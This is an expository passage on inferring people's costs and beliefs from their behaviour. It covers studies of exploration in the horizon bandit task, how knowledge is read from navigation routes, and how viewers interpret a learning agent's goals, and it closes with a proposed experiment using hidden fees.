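Comparing short games with long ones helps separate a liking for an unfamiliar lever from a wish to learn about it. The earlier learner, with β at 20, has an unfamiliar lever that costs her 0.03 to pull. She tries it 35 per cent of the time with one pull left, and tries it first 68 per cent of the time with two left. Someone who enjoyed pulling the lever by 0.03, but ignored what she could learn, would try it 65 per cent of the time in both cases. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains that the games with one free choice provide a baseline for people's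 attraction or aversion to ambiguity, and for how variable their choices are.

*A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration* defines two measures that compare people's choices in long games with those in short ones. Directed exploration is how much more often in long games people choose the less familiar machine, after seeing one payout from it and three from the other. Random exploration is how much more often in long games they choose the machine with the lower average payout, after seeing two payouts from each.

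Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, gave 236 people the horizon task and two other bandit tasks, and retested 175 of them six weeks later. In one of the other tasks, people made ten choices between two arms whose average rewards sometimes drifted. In the other, they made 200 choices among four arms whose average rewards all drifted continually.

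The table shows how strongly uncertainty about an arm attracted people to it, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets. For the horizon task, it shows the difference in this attraction between long and short games. Units differ between tasks, so only the signs are comparable. Reliability measures how well differences between people persisted from one session to the next, and would be 1 if they persisted perfectly.

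| Task | First session | Second session | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon task | 0.81 (0.48 to 1.14) | 1.18 (0.76 to 1.59) | 0.30 |
| Two arms | 0.10 (0.08 to 0.12) | 0.13 (0.11 to 0.15) | 0.51 |
| Four drifting arms | −0.41 (−0.62 to −0.21) | −0.47 (−0.69 to −0.26) | 0.51 |

On average, people chose the less familiar machine more often when they had more choices left, in both sessions. Witte and colleagues also measured whether people followed the average payouts less closely in long games, a behavior similar to random exploration. This effect appeared in the first session (0.74, interval from 0.07 to 1.35) but not in the second (−0.07, from −0.86 to 0.71).

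The first result suggests that an observer should include the number of remaining choices in a model of a human learner. It doesn't show that people plan like the Bayes-adaptive learner, because a learner following one of the upper-confidence rules described earlier would also explore more in longer games. The exploration bonus in that rule depends on the total number of pulls, and it would be about 20 per cent larger in a game of ten pulls than in a game of five.

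The low reliability matters if the observer wants to know about one person rather than people in general. With a reliability of 0.30, someone who scores well above average in one session will probably score much closer to average in the next. The reliability is low partly because the horizon measure subtracts one noisy score from another. Low reliability also limits what researchers can learn by relating exploration to other traits, such as how steeply people discount later rewards. Even a perfectly measured trait that determined the whole stable part of a person's directed exploration would correlate with their score in one session at only about 0.55.

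Witte and colleagues also checked the calculations on simulated data. They fitted each model to people's choices, simulated new choices from the fitted parameters, and fitted the model again to the simulated choices. The second fit recovered the parameters reasonably well, but less accurately for the horizon task than for the others. In the two-arm task, the estimates for the influence of expected value and for random exploration that depends on uncertainty had a correlation of −0.79, so the two effects were hard to tell apart. Counting how often people switched arms gave a more reliable measure than any model parameter.

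The negative values for the four drifting arms are harder to explain. What people learn about a drifting arm soon goes out of date, which gives them less reason to explore but no reason to avoid uncertain arms. They may have disliked uncertainty, or they may have tended to repeat recent choices, which would look the same in a model that leaves out habits. Measures of directed exploration from the two tasks with drifting arms correlated at 0.39 with each other, but at only 0.12 and 0.17 with the horizon measure.

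After simplifying the models, Witte and colleagues found two factors that applied across tasks, one for following expected value and one for directed exploration. Neither correlated significantly with how exploratory people said they were. Both were closely related to working memory, so an observer who thinks someone dislikes unfamiliar options may partly be measuring how well that person keeps track of them. A questionnaire about general habits doesn't test beliefs directly. To do that, the experimenter would have to ask people, just before they chose, what reward they expected from each arm.

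### Reading knowledge from routes

In the horizon task, the experimenter knows which payouts each person has seen, but there is no record of what someone walking through a town already knows about it. In *What do you know?*, Schultheis, Schönfeld and colleagues (2025) use the route a person takes to a goal to infer which parts of the environment she knows. Their method assumes that she starts with partial knowledge and revises her plan when she discovers something new.

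Suppose a woman walks past a passage that would have shortened her trip. Before she set out, the observer thought it equally likely that she knew about the passage or didn't. He expects someone who knows about it to use it nine times in ten, and someone who doesn't to find it by chance one time in ten. After seeing her walk past, he puts the probability that she knew at 0.10.

This assumes that everyone wants the shortest route. If one person in three dislikes the passage enough never to use it, the probability that she knew, given the same observation, is 0.30. So he can't infer what she knows without assuming something about her costs.

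Schultheis describes the navigation model as a search for the shortest path with an added penalty for uncertainty. This makes it practical to compare many possible states of knowledge, but the penalty can only discourage someone from entering an unfamiliar street, even when the value of the information she would gain is a reason to enter it.

Schultheis, Schönfeld and colleagues tested the method on simulated routes and on routes that people took in an online experiment. They report that their model describes human navigation under uncertainty well and reveals what people know in an easily interpreted form. People in this model learn as they go, but the method infers their knowledge, not their costs. A good check is to show different people different parts of the map beforehand, then see whether the observer can tell from their routes who saw what.

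Sometimes a route doesn't reveal exactly what someone knows. *People can infer the magnitude of other people's knowledge* points out that people often have a rough idea of how much another person knows even so. An observer may be able to tell that a visitor is a stranger to the town without knowing what she believes about the alley. He then has reason not to treat her as an expert, but he can't work out her costs from that alone.

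### How people read other agents

People infer costs and beliefs from behaviour all the time, and their judgements are another source of evidence. In Baker and colleagues' food-cart experiment, volunteers judged a drawn figure who gathers information by walking over to look. Because the figure was not a real person, there was no true answer to check the volunteers' judgements against.

Researchers know a learning program's rewards, so they can check people's judgements against them. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) showed nine people videos of a Q-learning program finding its way across a frozen lake with holes in the ice. They asked the viewers to think aloud and sorted their 264 statements by topic. The topics included the program's goals, its knowledge, how it made decisions and how it learned.

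One viewer inferred that the program wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward didn't include safety. The mistake is understandable, because a program that falls through the ice doesn't reach the exit, so it learns to avoid the holes. The viewer mistook a means of reaching the goal for part of the goal. The difference would matter if falling became harmless, because a program whose only goal was to reach the exit would then have no reason to avoid the holes.

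In a second study, 34 people watched clips from the beginning, middle and end of training for two simulated robots. One cleaned a room without breaking the furniture, and the other pushed a box of medication across a table. Viewers thought the cleaning robot learned faster at first and the pushing robot learned faster later, which matched the rewards the robots received. Early on, some viewers said a robot lacked knowledge or was trying to learn about its surroundings, but such comments had almost disappeared by the last clips.

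So people can recognise that an agent is learning and roughly follow its progress. But Hilpert and colleagues had told these viewers what each robot's rewards were, so the second study doesn't test whether people can infer rewards from learning. It would if the experimenters didn't tell viewers the rewards and asked them to choose among several possible ones after each clip.

### Learners whose costs are known

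The table compares the studies of people by what the participants didn't know and whether they could learn it.

| Study | What people were unsure of | Kind of uncertainty | What the researchers inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | where a blurred target was | sensory noise | perceptual uncertainty, effort cost and beliefs about motion |
| Lunar Lander | how the spacecraft moved | false beliefs, treated as fixed | beliefs about the game's physics |
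| Navigation | parts of the map | ignorance that shrinks along the way | knowledge of the map |
| Horizon task | what two machines paid | ignorance that people can choose to reduce | how value and uncertainty affect choices |
| Finger movements | how 19 joints moved a cursor | ignorance that shrinks with practice | effort cost and learning rates |

None of these studies recovers costs from human learners whose true costs the researchers know. Kamboj and colleagues came closest with the finger movements, because they fitted an effort cost to people who were learning, but they had no independent measure of that cost. Animal studies also lack such a measure, including Ashwood and colleagues' work with mice and the reaching data that Schultheis used.

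Effort may be one of the easier costs to check, because researchers can measure how much energy a movement uses. Rothkopf and Hayhoe (2025), in *Computational elements of natural vision*, describe people walking over rough ground, who take longer routes when the direct one has bigger changes in height. How they trade distance against changes in height depends on their leg length. An observer who inferred the cost of climbing from such routes could compare it with the walkers' energy use. The match wouldn't be perfect, because walkers also care about tripping, and they slow down and take shorter steps when they are less sure of their footing.

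Experimenters can also create a cost. In the game with two arms and two pulls, they could charge one group nothing for pulling the unknown arm and another group 0.1 per pull, and hide the fees from the observer. People may enjoy or dislike pulling that arm, but if the experimenters assign them to groups at random, those tastes should roughly cancel when the observer compares the groups, and he should find a cost difference of 0.1.

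Suppose participants behave like the Bayes-adaptive learner, with β at 10, and the unknown arm succeeds 30 per cent of the time. About 70 per cent of the first group and 34 per cent of the second will try the unknown arm first. An observer who models them as learners recovers the correct fees, 0 and 0.1. An observer who assumes they already know the success rate infers that the first group gets 0.28 of enjoyment from pulling the arm and the second group 0.13, a difference of 0.15 instead of 0.1. He overestimates the difference because a learner who starts with the unknown arm expects to pull it 1.5 times on average, so the fee affects her first choice 1.5 times as much as he thinks.

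With 200 people in each group, chance would typically shift the observer's estimate of the difference by about 0.02, so the experiment could detect the error. He would also have to know β, which he could estimate from separate rounds in which participants already know the success rate.
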